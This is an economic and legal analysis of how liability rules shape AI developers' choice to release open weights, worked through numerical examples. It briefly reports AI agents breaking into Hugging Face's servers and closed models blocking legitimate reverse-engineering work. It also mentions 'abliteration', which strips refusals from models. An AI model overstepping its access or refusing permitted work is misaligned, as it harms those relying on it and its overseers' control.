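# How liability rules affect the decision to release AI model weights: an economic analysis

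## What is the economic question about liability for released weights?

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. Economists study it mainly for its effect on behaviour before anyone gets hurt. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and perhaps to give up the activity that causes them. The same reasoning applies to developers of large AI models, who can either keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it or publish it for anyone to download. Publication spreads the benefits widely but puts the dangers beyond the developer's control. The economic question is which liability rule, if any, would lead developers to publish the models whose benefits exceed their harms, take worthwhile precautions with those models, and hold back the rest.

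*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a model's weights as the numerical parameters that define its behaviour. A large model has billions of weights, which are expensive to train, but anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Under *closed release*, people can use the model only through the developer's own service, which the developer can monitor and withdraw. Open weights are not quite the same as open-source software, because many developers who publish weights keep the training data and much of the code private. The weights are what matter for liability because they are enough to use and change the model.

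Both American and Chinese companies publish model weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have open-weight models, and the Chinese company Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models in certain categories. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

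### What changes when the weights are public

Open release differs from closed release in four ways that matter for liability: the developer cannot undo it, copies are free, other people can modify the model, and the developer keeps no record of what they do with it.

A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake can recall the cars. The developer of a closed model can respond even faster by tightening its safeguards, cutting off a customer or switching the model off. When Anthropic found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer cannot do any of this to weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to take almost all of its precautions before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model. According to Özcan and colleagues,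 the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring these models after release is so difficult.

Because weights can be copied freely, a developer that publishes them makes one decision and afterwards neither limits the number of copies nor collects a payment for each. A manufacturer of explosives, by contrast, sells a certain quantity, earns something on each sale and can stop selling. A licence can forbid particular uses of the weights, but it can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

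Users who have the weights can train the model further on data of their choice, a process called fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the original cost. Much of the appeal of open weights is that a firm can fit a model to its own needs in this way. The same access also lets users remove the safeguards. One technique, "abliteration", makes a model stop refusing requests, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes. The model that causes harm may therefore differ from the one the developer tested, and several people may have contributed to it. EU product law deals with part of this problem. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's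 control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. This rule does not cover a criminal who alters a model for private use, because the altered model is never put back on the market.

Finally, users can run open-weight models on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see the requests or the answers. Anthropic could find the misuse of Claude only because the traffic passed through its service. Without such records, a victim may also be unable to show which model an attacker used.

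The features that make an open release hard to control can also make it useful. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked its reverse engineering, which they misclassified as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. This kind of help is an *external benefit*, value that users and the public gain from a release but the developer does not collect.

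### Two liability rules, and what economists want from them

Tort law is the body of law under which people sue those who injured them. By default, it places everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Under the rule of *negligence*, the injurer pays only if it failed to take such care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay, but a driver who was driving carefully when the cyclist swerved into her path does not.

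Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. They think a court could conceivably treat the release of very powerful AI models the same way, but they give two reasons for doubt. Courts hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession, as published weights have.

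To compare liability rules, economists separate two things an injurer controls. *Care* means the precautions taken during a risky activity. A driver takes care by slowing down in the rain and maintaining her brakes; a developer takes care by testing a model or removing dangerous knowledge from it. The *activity level* is whether and how much the injurer does the activity, such as how many miles the driver covers or how many models the developer releases. The distinction matters because care seldom removes all the risk. Even a faultless driver roughly doubles her chance of a collision if she doubles her mileage.

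*Expected harm*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is a common measure for rare disasters and frequent mishaps. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 house fire is an expected harm of $500.

The economic aim is to minimize the sum of expected harm and precaution costs, less the benefits of the activity, which can mean accepting some accidents. If a dog causes an expected $500 of bites a year, a fence that costs $200 a year and reduces this to $100 is worth building. A second fence that costs another $200 a year and reduces it to $50 is not, because it prevents only $50 of harm. With one fence, the fence and the remaining bites cost $300 a year in total, so keeping the dog makes sense only if its owner and everyone else who enjoys it value its company at more than that. Choosing the fence is a question of care, while choosing whether to have the dog is a question of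 activity level.

Not everyone thinks this is what tort law is for. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), believes that justice between the injurer and the injured is central to the law's structure, but he still evaluates AI liability mostly by its consequences for society, for three reasons. First, when the risks are very large, as with a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and providing benefits may outweigh what two litigants owe each other. Second, there are arguments from justice both for and against making a careful injurer pay. Third, a rule that is fair between the two parties may still be objectionable if it deprives everyone else of useful tools, such as those for defence. The third reason matters particularly for open weights, because many of the people who gain or lose from a release will never appear in court.

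### A developer decides whether to publish

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must choose between selling access to it and publishing the weights. Every figure below measures the effect of open release relative to a closed release of the same model, so the closed release counts as zero. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real model.

Suppose open release brings the developer $30 million, net of lost subscriptions. The money might come from customers for its other services, or from improvements that outsiders make and the developer can use. Outsiders gain an external benefit, E, of unspecified size. Release also creates a chance of one very bad accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe such a case, in which a criminal uses a model to write a destructive computer worm that he could not have written without it. Suppose the damage is $6 billion.

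If the developer takes no precautions, the probability of the accident is 1 in 60, and the expected harm is $6 billion ÷ 60 = $100 million. If it tests the model and removes dangerous knowledge before release, the probability falls to 1 in 100 and the expected harm to $60 million. These precautions cost $10 million. The value of an open release to society as a whole is then

developer's gain + E − cost of precautions − expected harm.

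| $ million, relative to closed release | Closed release | Open, no precautions | Open, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| External benefit | 0 | E | E |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Value to society | 0 | E − 70 | E − 40 |

The precautions are the equivalent of the first fence. They cost $10 million and avert $40 million of expected harm, so a careful open release is $30 million better than a careless one, whatever the value of E. Whether the developer should publish at all depends on E. A careful release costs society $70 million in precautions and remaining harm, and the developer gains $30 million from it, so it is socially worthwhile only if E, the gain to outsiders, exceeds $40 million. If E is $100 million, publishing with precautions leaves society $60 million better off than a closed release. If E is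 $25 million, it leaves society $15 million worse off, and the model should stay closed.

Without liability, the developer compares $30 million from a careless release with $20 million from a careful one and nothing from a closed one, so it publishes without precautions. It does so whatever the value of E, because neither the harm nor the external benefit enters its accounts. If E is $100 million, releasing the model is the right choice, but society is $30 million worse off than under a careful release. If E is $25 million, the model should not have been released at all, and society is $45 million worse off than under a closed release. Liability can add the harm to the developer's accounts, but it does not by itself add E.

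The example assumes that a 1-in-100 chance of losing $6 billion is exactly as bad as losing $60 million for certain. A society that dreads very large losses more than in proportion to their size would demand a higher E. The example also assumes that the developer can pay a $6 billion judgment, which may be more than it owns. The biggest gap is that nobody can look up E or the probabilities for a real model. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they use related figures, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. An average over all open-source software gives little idea of what one more model is worth, especially since E should count only what people gain beyond what a closed version would have given them. On the harm side, they warn that without testing in advance, people may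 discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused.

Legal scholars disagree about which rule would do best under this much uncertainty. Ramakrishnan observes that most of those who have written about AI consider negligence a poor fit and prefer a stricter or more specialised rule. He defends negligence, partly because it can take external benefits into account. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different uses and harms, and they reject the search for a single rule.

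### The law in late 2026

US law is unsettled. Ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, which would bring in the partly strict rules of product liability. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, while OpenAI, which faces twelve coordinated cases in California, calls ChatGPT a service (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In late November OpenAI asked another federal court in Florida to dismiss amended suits over a mass shooting (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). These disputes concern chatbots that the companies run themselves, so even a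 clear ruling might not settle the position of a developer that publishes weights. In Congress, Senate negotiators have a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness, and free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). Member states still have to write the directive into national law, and days before the deadline Ireland had published no draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A separate proposed AI Liability Directive was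 withdrawn, and EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc reported in October (*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

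## Is releasing weights a question of how carefully, or of whether at all?

Negligence already applies to AI developers in the United States, but strict liability for publishing weights would probably require a new court ruling or a statute. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave the main economic reason for preferring strict liability. Both rules can lead an injurer to take reasonable care, but only strict liability makes the injurer consider the harm that remains despite that care when deciding whether to act at all. The argument assumes that courts applying negligence judge how carefully people acted, not whether they should have acted. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts would treat the release of an AI model this way.

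### Shavell's result

In Shavell's simplest case, the injurer and the victims are strangers, and only the injurer can affect the risk. It chooses a level of care, x, and a level of activity, y, which may be zero. Each unit of activity causes expected harm of l(x), which falls as the injurer takes more care. If a(x, y) is the value of the activity to the injurer after the cost of care, the value to society is

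a(x, y) − y × l(x).

A strictly liable injurer pays for all the harm, so this formula also describes its own payoff, and its best choices are also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that takes the care the court requires pays no damages, so the second term drops out of its payoff. The injurer will meet the standard unless it is extremely demanding, because meeting it costs less than paying for accidents. But it will then increase its activity until another unit is worth nothing to it, even though each unit still puts other people at risk.

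*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) illustrates the difference with a car trip. Suppose driving carefully costs the driver $50 and still causes an expected $70 of harm to others. The trip is worthwhile for society only if the driver values it at more than $120. A strictly liable driver makes the same comparison, but under negligence a careful driver takes the trip whenever they value it at more than $50.

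The developer in the running example faces a similar decision. Suppose that E, the external benefit of an open release, is only $10 million.

| $ million, relative to closed release | Closed release | Open, no precautions | Open, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff without liability | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Developer's payoff under negligence | 0 | −70 | 20 |
| Developer's payoff under strict liability | 0 | −70 | −40 |
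| Value to society if E = 10 | 0 | −60 | −30 |

Under negligence, the developer would expect to pay $100 million in damages if it were careless, so it takes the precautions and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. It gains $20 million from a careful release, so it publishes the weights, even though the victims bear $60 million of expected harm and society loses $30 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay that $60 million itself. It would lose $40 million on a careful release, so it keeps the model closed.

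Without liability, the developer publishes carelessly and society loses $60 million. The three rules therefore rank as in Shavell's general result, with strict liability best and no liability worst. Under negligence, any developer that stood to gain between $10 million and $60 million would publish, although society would be better off if it did not. The low value of E matters, because a strictly liable developer that gains $30 million would withhold the model even if E were $100 million.

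A negligence court can partly make up for this by demanding more care than would otherwise make sense, as Shavell noted in 1980. Suppose a further safeguard costs $25 million and reduces expected harm by only $5 million, so it isn't worth the money as a precaution. If a court required it anyway, the developer would lose $5 million by publishing and would keep the model closed, which is the right result. But the method is crude, because a developer that stood to gain $50 million would install the safeguard and publish anyway. Society would then lose another $20 million on top of the $10 million that the release already cost it.

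Shavell also considered accidents that victims can help prevent. A company can protect itself from a computer worm by installing security updates and keeping backups, but it has less reason to do so if it expects full compensation. Courts can reduce or refuse damages to careless victims. Even then, a careful victim has no financial reason to limit its exposure, for instance by connecting fewer machines to the internet. No liability rule can get both sides' activity levels right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice between the rules depends on which side's activity is more important to control.

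Shavell believes the injurer's activity is usually the more important one to control, partly because people have strong reasons to avoid serious injury whether or not anyone will compensate them. He acknowledges that this reason does not apply when only property is at risk. His argument therefore supports strict liability more strongly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that could help someone write a computer worm.

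### What do negligence courts examine?

Shavell pointed out in his 1980 article that the activity level matters to his result only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. Injurers would choose badly in the same way about anything else courts left out, such as how much a firm spends on safety research. The result therefore does not require a natural division between care and activity, and whether publishing weights counts as one or the other depends on what courts are willing to examine.

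Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build their systems given how little anyone knows about making them safe. *The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) compares an AI developer to the driver of an SUV who runs over a pedestrian. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other road users or whether the SUV's benefits over a lighter car justified the added danger.

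In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies this to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then unreleased. He thought OpenAI would probably not be liable if it did all the standard testing and someone then got around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. He argues that one can describe the release of a risky model either as too much activity or as too little care in developing and releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. He cites Stephen Gilles's 1992 article *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* for the general point that many risky decisions fit both descriptions. He also thinks the label does not settle the matter, because courts can find it negligent to do something that nobody can do at an acceptable risk.

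Two of the cases he cites are *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania Supreme Court case about a drug, and *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. In *Lance*, the court described a drugmaker's duty as a continuum from warning of dangers, to giving stronger warnings, to not selling the drug at all. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

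Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims, as they would a pedestrian's complaint that a driver took a needlessly long route. He attributes this partly to social norms, which permit ordinary driving even when a particular trip is hard to justify. He sees no similar norm permitting the release of a dangerous AI system because its behaviour was hard to predict. He adds that juries will not be thinking about the economist's distinction. Under California's standard instruction, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation.

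These authorities show that a court can condemn an activity as a whole, but they do not show that it would condemn the release of a useful model. The *Lance* court was discussing drugs too harmful for anyone to use, whereas most people who download an open-weight model will do no harm with it. In *Bolton*, the cricket club won because the chance of a ball hitting anyone outside the ground was so small. Lord Reid's remark refers only to the size of the risk, so a court that took it literally might stop a release with large benefits as readily as one with small ones.

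A comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, part of an influential series of summaries of American tort law, comes closer to the economic test. It compares the risk with the social utility of the conduct itself or of how the defendant carried it out. But negligence claims against an entire activity are "uncommon", according to the later Restatement (Third), which Shavell quotes.

The current lawsuits over chatbots do not resolve the disagreement. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Instead, developers have claimed that they took reasonable precautions. He takes this as a sign that they do not expect the first defence to work, but we would also expect this pattern if Weil were right that courts concentrate on precautions.

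### How open weights differ from driving

Shavell's model treats an activity as something repeated, like a driver deciding whether to take each trip, so doubling the activity doubles the expected harm. A developer decides once whether to publish an AI model's weights, and other people then choose how much to use it.

Shavell analyzed a related problem for durable goods such as lawn mowers. The expected number of accidents depends on how many mowers the manufacturer sells, how safe they are and how often the owners mow. He was concerned with owners who injure themselves, but separating the manufacturer's choices from the owner's use is also useful for models whose users injure strangers. Liability on the developer can affect how many models it releases, how capable they are and how carefully it prepares them, but not how much people use a model after downloading it.

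Suppose an open-weight model is twice as popular as its developer expected, which raises the probability of the $6 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. Expected harm rises to $120 million, but by then the developer can only wait to see whether it will have to pay. Strict liability can therefore make the developer consider downstream use only as far as it can forecast that use before release.

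The developer's choice is also less flexible than the driver's. A strictly liable driver can give up the least valuable trips and keep the rest, but a developer has to accept or reject all uses together, because it cannot publish weights for hospitals and software companies while withholding them from criminals. It can still adjust somewhat by publishing a less capable model and keeping its most capable one closed.

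This makes the decision to release weights openly look more like a question of care than the decision to drive does, at least when the developer could offer the same model through its own service. A court could then treat keeping the weights closed as a precaution. American judges often use Judge Learned Hand's test, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the example, keeping the weights closed costs the developer $20 million, the net gain from a careful open release, and costs outsiders $10 million. This total burden of $30 million is less than the $60 million of expected harm it would prevent, so publishing the weights is negligent even with the other precautions. If the cost to outsiders, E, were $100 million, the burden would be $120 million and publishing would be reasonable.

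Ramakrishnan takes a similar view in discussing a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of its newest model. He notes that open release helps the developer in court because victims will find it harder to prove causation. He argues that under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the greater chance that a court will find it careless for choosing the riskier form of release without adequate reason.

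But Weil's SUV example also covers this kind of choice. The driver could have bought a lighter car, and Weil says courts would not ask why she did not. Ramakrishnan's answer about social norms is also weaker here than for dangerous AI systems in general. A developer could point out that publishing weights is common practice and that more than 70 companies signed the July 2026 letter against prohibiting it. The comparison with closed release helps even less if the developer, such as a university, has no service through which to sell access. The court would then have to decide whether the developer should have withheld the model altogether.

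Even strict liability would not cover some harms from a release. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of Meta publishing Llama 4. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But suppose Chinese companies learned from the model, OpenAI rushed out a product to stay ahead of them, and that product hurt someone. Nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for that injury, so Meta would have no reason to count such harm when deciding whether to publish. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of open release may therefore be necessary.

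### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil wants courts to apply the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which already imposes strict liability for explosives and wild animals, to the decision to release weights. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

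The first requirement makes economic sense. Strict liability adds most when a large risk remains after reasonable precautions, because a careful injurer would not pay for that risk under a negligence rule. In the example, $60 million of the original $100 million of expected harm remains. Shavell also observed that the law tends to impose strict liability where the injurer is doing something distinctive and the victims are going about their ordinary lives. This describes the release of a very capable model reasonably well, since a worm can harm people who were only using their computers.

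Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the July 2026 break-in shows why frontier AI development belongs in this category. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had tested them in an isolated environment with tightly restricted network access. These precautions were not obviously careless, but they failed. However, the incident is better evidence about models that act on their own than about published weights, because no criminal was directing OpenAI's agents.

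The doctrine is harder to apply when a criminal is involved. The first requirement is that the activity would be dangerous even if *everyone* involved took reasonable care, and someone who writes a destructive worm is not taking reasonable care. Similarly, the Restatement attributes the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale. Courts are also reluctant to apply the doctrine to objects that have left the defendant's possession, which is another obstacle for anyone who sues over published weights.

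Bills in Rhode Island and New York would leave this gap open. As Weil describes them, they would make the developer liable, even if it had been careful, for conduct by an AI system that would be wrongful if a human did it. This liability would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the harm or was negligent. If a criminal deliberately used open weights to write a worm, the developer's liability would still depend on negligence or some other rule.

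The second requirement, that the activity be uncommon, is harder to justify on economic grounds. American courts have at various times found it common to operate a dam, spray pesticides, transport hazardous substances and display fireworks. Shavell found no other country that limits strict liability in this way, and he believes the advisers to the first Restatement invented the requirement in the 1930s. He argues that if it is desirable to hold one blasting company strictly liable, it is no less desirable when there are others. The exemption is particularly harmful because common activities cause accidents more often.

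The requirement could soon matter for open weights, because if many developers publish models with dangerous capabilities, courts may decide that the activity is common. Ramakrishnan expects such capabilities to spread as more developers, including foreign ones, become able to build these models. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

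Shavell's criticism does not fully apply to releasing weights. It holds when the harm from one company's activity does not depend on what other companies do, as when two blasting companies each destroy a different house. But if a criminal can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one may add little to the danger. The number of similar models already available therefore affects how much harm a new release causes, although a fixed exemption for common activities is a poor way to account for this.

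A legislature could avoid these doctrinal problems by imposing strict liability only for particular dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could draw the line without making the same judgments as a negligence court. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own may seem abnormally dangerous, but the answer is less clear for a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software, or only in simple software. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also opposes a single strict rule for all AI harms, partly because an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot. He would use legislation for specific activities that could cause a catastrophe. A legislature could at least draw the line in advance and on the basis of danger alone, while a negligence court also has to consider the benefits of each release.

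### What a court would have to know

If courts accept that publishing weights can itself be negligent, their task becomes much harder. The precautions in the example are worth taking however much the developer and outsiders gain from the release, so a court that examined only how careful the developer was could ignore those gains. To decide whether the developer should have published the weights at all, a court would need to know both gains and the expected harm that remains after the precautions are taken.

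Shavell doubted that courts could decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. If they could make such judgments accurately, the weakness he identified in negligence would largely disappear. With E at $10 million, a court would find the release negligent and the developer would owe damages despite its precautions, so the developer would keep the model closed, as it would under strict liability.

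Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly decide whether a product's remaining risk makes it unreasonably dangerous to sell. A court would also face a simpler question about a model than about mileage, since it would have to approve or condemn one release, not find the best amount of an activity. But the evidence would be worse, because neither side could put a reliable figure on E, whereas a driver can explain why she made a trip.

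Shavell did expect courts to consider the activity level when they could easily see what it should be. His example was a person who moves next to an existing nuisance and then complains about it. This suggests that Ramakrishnan is most likely to be right about extreme cases, such as an open model that can design new pathogens and has few benefits that safer models lack. When the harms and benefits are more evenly balanced, a court may well ask only whether the developer ran the usual tests, as Weil predicts.

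Strict liability would spare the court this inquiry. Once the victim had shown that the model caused the harm, the court would only have to measure the damage. Weil considers this a practical advantage in such a technical field. The developer would have to do the weighing before release instead. It knows its own gain and probably understands the risks better than a judge would, but it has no financial reason to include E.

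## Should a developer pay for all the harm when it collects little of the benefit?

In the running example, strict liability gave a better result than negligence when the external benefit, E, was only $10 million. Suppose instead that E is $200 million because thousands of companies, hospitals and universities can adapt the model, without paying the developer, for tasks that the developer's own service could not do for them.

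| $ million, relative to closed release | Closed release | Open, no precautions | Open, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff under negligence | 0 | −70 | 20 |
| Developer's payoff under strict liability | 0 | −70 | −40 |
| Value to society if E = 200 | 0 | 130 | 160 |

A careful release is now worth $160 million to society. Outsiders gain $200 million, the developer gains $20 million after paying for its precautions, and the victims bear $60 million of expected harm. The developer's payoffs have not changed, so it still publishes under negligence and keeps the model closed under strict liability. Keeping it closed now costs society $160 million. Economists call it *overdeterrence* when liability stops conduct whose benefits to society exceed its harms.

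E does not affect the developer's choices, but a careful release is worthwhile only if E exceeds $40 million. Strict liability therefore gives the wrong result when E is above $40 million, and negligence does when E is below it. The mistake costs more the further E is from $40 million.

A legislature would have to choose one rule for many models without knowing E for each. Ten models might match the example except in their external benefits, with an E of $10 million for nine of them and $400 million for the tenth, which becomes hugely popular. Under negligence, developers publish all ten. The first nine releases cost society $30 million each, or $270 million in total, and the tenth benefits society by $360 million, for a net gain of $90 million. Under strict liability, developers publish none and society gains nothing. Negligence is the better rule for this group, even though it gives the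 wrong result for nine of the ten models, because the average E of $49 million exceeds the $40 million at which a release breaks even for society.

### Hylton's theory

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how much of an activity's benefit, as well as its risk, falls on other people. Strict liability suits activities whose external harms far exceed their external benefits, while negligence suits those where the two are roughly equal. Hylton is addressing two questions he thinks the usual economic explanation leaves open. That explanation favors strict liability when reducing injurers' activity matters more than reducing victims' activity, but it does not make clear when that is so, or why the law should not hold both sides strictly liable.

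Under negligence, a careful injurer ignores the harm that remains despite its care, which leads it to do too much of the activity. It also ignores the benefit to others, which leads it to do too little. If the harm and the benefit are about the same size, the two errors cancel out. Strict liability corrects only the first error, so the injurer then does too little.

The running example can show how much larger the harm needs to be. The expected harm of a careful release is still $60 million, but the developer's gain after paying for precautions now varies from one developer to another.

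| E ($ million) | A careful release is worthwhile if the net gain exceeds | Negligence gives the wrong result if the net gain is between | Strict liability gives the wrong result if the net gain is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 and 50 | 50 and 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 and 30 | 30 and 60 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 and 10 | 10 and 60 |
| 200 | −140 | −140 and 0 | −140 and 60 |

The ranges are equal when E is $30 million, half the expected harm. If all the net gains in the table are equally likely, strict liability does better when the expected harm is more than twice the external benefit, and negligence does better when it is less. As the last row shows, negligence cannot lead a developer to publish if publishing would lose money even without damages, although the release might be worth a great deal to everyone else.

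Hylton's theory also depends on whether people expose each other to similar risks. Drivers do, but a company whose computers are destroyed by a worm has usually not exposed the developer to a similar risk. This favors strict liability for open weights, while a large E favors negligence. Hylton later wrote in *Nuisance* (2014), about the law that protects people's use of their land from interference, that liability leads to the right level of activity when external costs are substantially greater than external benefits *or* are not reciprocal to other background costs. Either condition therefore appears to be sufficient. Taken literally, that would justify making the developer pay even when E is $200 million. But the developer would then not release the weights, and society would be $160 million worse off, so for a developer like this one, the comparison of harms and benefits has to come before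 the question of reciprocity.

Hylton presents his theory mainly as an explanation of existing law. In *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*, Hylton (2024) calls this a positive theory and distinguishes it from a normative one, which sets out the best possible system. His explanation fits American law, where courts use strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, and negligence almost everywhere else. *The Domain of Torts* makes the related claim that the form of liability depends on whether the injurer was seeking a private or a public benefit. A developer that publishes weights may be seeking both. Even if courts have sorted older activities sensibly, somebody still has to decide whether a new one belongs under strict liability or negligence.

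Ramakrishnan relies on Hylton in arguing that negligence is the better rule for AI. He thinks general-purpose technologies are especially likely to benefit people who do not pay for them, and he compares large AI models to computers and the internet. The comparison makes a substantial E plausible for AI as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about whether one more open model would have an E above or below $40 million.

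### Should an activity that cannot pay for its harm stop?

An older view is that an activity should stop if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does. In the 1880 English case *Powell v. Fall*, the court said that a dangerous machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed" if the owner's reward from using it will not cover the damage. If using the machine is profitable, the owner can afford to compensate the victims.

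Shavell responds similarly to the common complaint that strict liability discourages useful activities. He argues that if an injurer collects all the benefits of an activity but does less of it under strict liability, the reduction is evidence that some of the activity was not worth doing.

The argument fails when other people receive much of the benefit, because the owner's reward then understates what the machine is worth. Shavell gives the example of a railway that extends its service to a town. The railway does not know how much each passenger values the trip, so it cannot charge each of them that amount, and the town may gain more than the railway earns. A developer that publishes its weights is a more extreme case because it charges nothing for them. In the running example, its net gain of $20 million does not cover the $60 million of expected harm, so the court in *Powell* would have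 stopped the release whether E was zero or $200 million.

Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some highly beneficial products, such as vaccines, off the market or reduced their supply. He cites Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded vaccine manufacturers from liability, research flourished, several new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilized. This is good evidence that liability can discourage a product with large external benefits, since a vaccinated person also protects others. But legal costs and mistaken claims may also have driven manufacturers away, so the evidence does not show that paying for the harm vaccines really cause was enough to do so.

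The court in *Powell* also argued from fairness that neither the injured person nor the community should bear the loss. A large E does not remove this objection. With E at $200 million, negligence produces the larger total by leaving the victims to bear $60 million of expected harm so that other people can gain $220 million. A defender of negligence has to accept that result or find another way to compensate the victims.

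### Strict liability with a subsidy

Shavell accepts that neither strict liability nor negligence produces the right amount of an activity with external benefits. Suppose each job a blasting company does causes $5,000 of harm to others but also brings the community $1,000 of benefits, perhaps because employed people commit fewer crimes. The company should pay $4,000 per job, the harm minus the benefit. It does too much blasting under negligence, where a careful company pays nothing, and too little under strict liability, where it pays $5,000. Shavell agrees with Hylton to the extent that larger external harms strengthen the case for strict liability and larger external benefits strengthen the case for negligence.

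But he thinks a legislature could avoid both mistakes by making the company strictly liable and paying it a subsidy of $1,000 per job, so that its net charge would be $4,000. The same method works in the running example. If the government pays a strictly liable developer a subsidy equal to E for publishing, the developer's payoff is E − 40 from a careful release and E − 70 from a careless one, which match the values to society. The developer therefore publishes with precautions if E is $200 million and keeps the model closed if E is $10 million.

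The subsidy does not work under a negligence rule. A careful developer would receive E on top of its $20 million and pay no damages, so it would publish regardless of the value of E, as it does without the subsidy.

Weil also prefers subsidies to lenient liability rules. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for harm makes sense only if making them pay would reduce the external benefits by more than it reduces the risk to others, and if there is no more precise way to reward those benefits. The first condition holds in the example with E at $200 million, because strict liability would prevent $60 million of expected harm but eliminate $200 million in external benefits. Weil's case then depends on the second condition. He points out that governments can use grants, tax credits and prizes, and that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies.

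However, a subsidy would affect the decision in the example only if it depended on publishing the weights. A developer that receives a $200 million research grant whether or not it publishes still loses $40 million by publishing. The size of existing AI subsidies is therefore weak evidence of whether they would offset strict liability for open releases.

The government would not need to know E exactly. If E is $200 million but officials estimate it at $60 million, the developer receives $60 million and still publishes. An error changes the developer's decision only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of $40 million. A uniform payment would be more dangerous, because if every open release earned $100 million, developers would also publish models with an E of $10 million, and society would lose $30 million on each.

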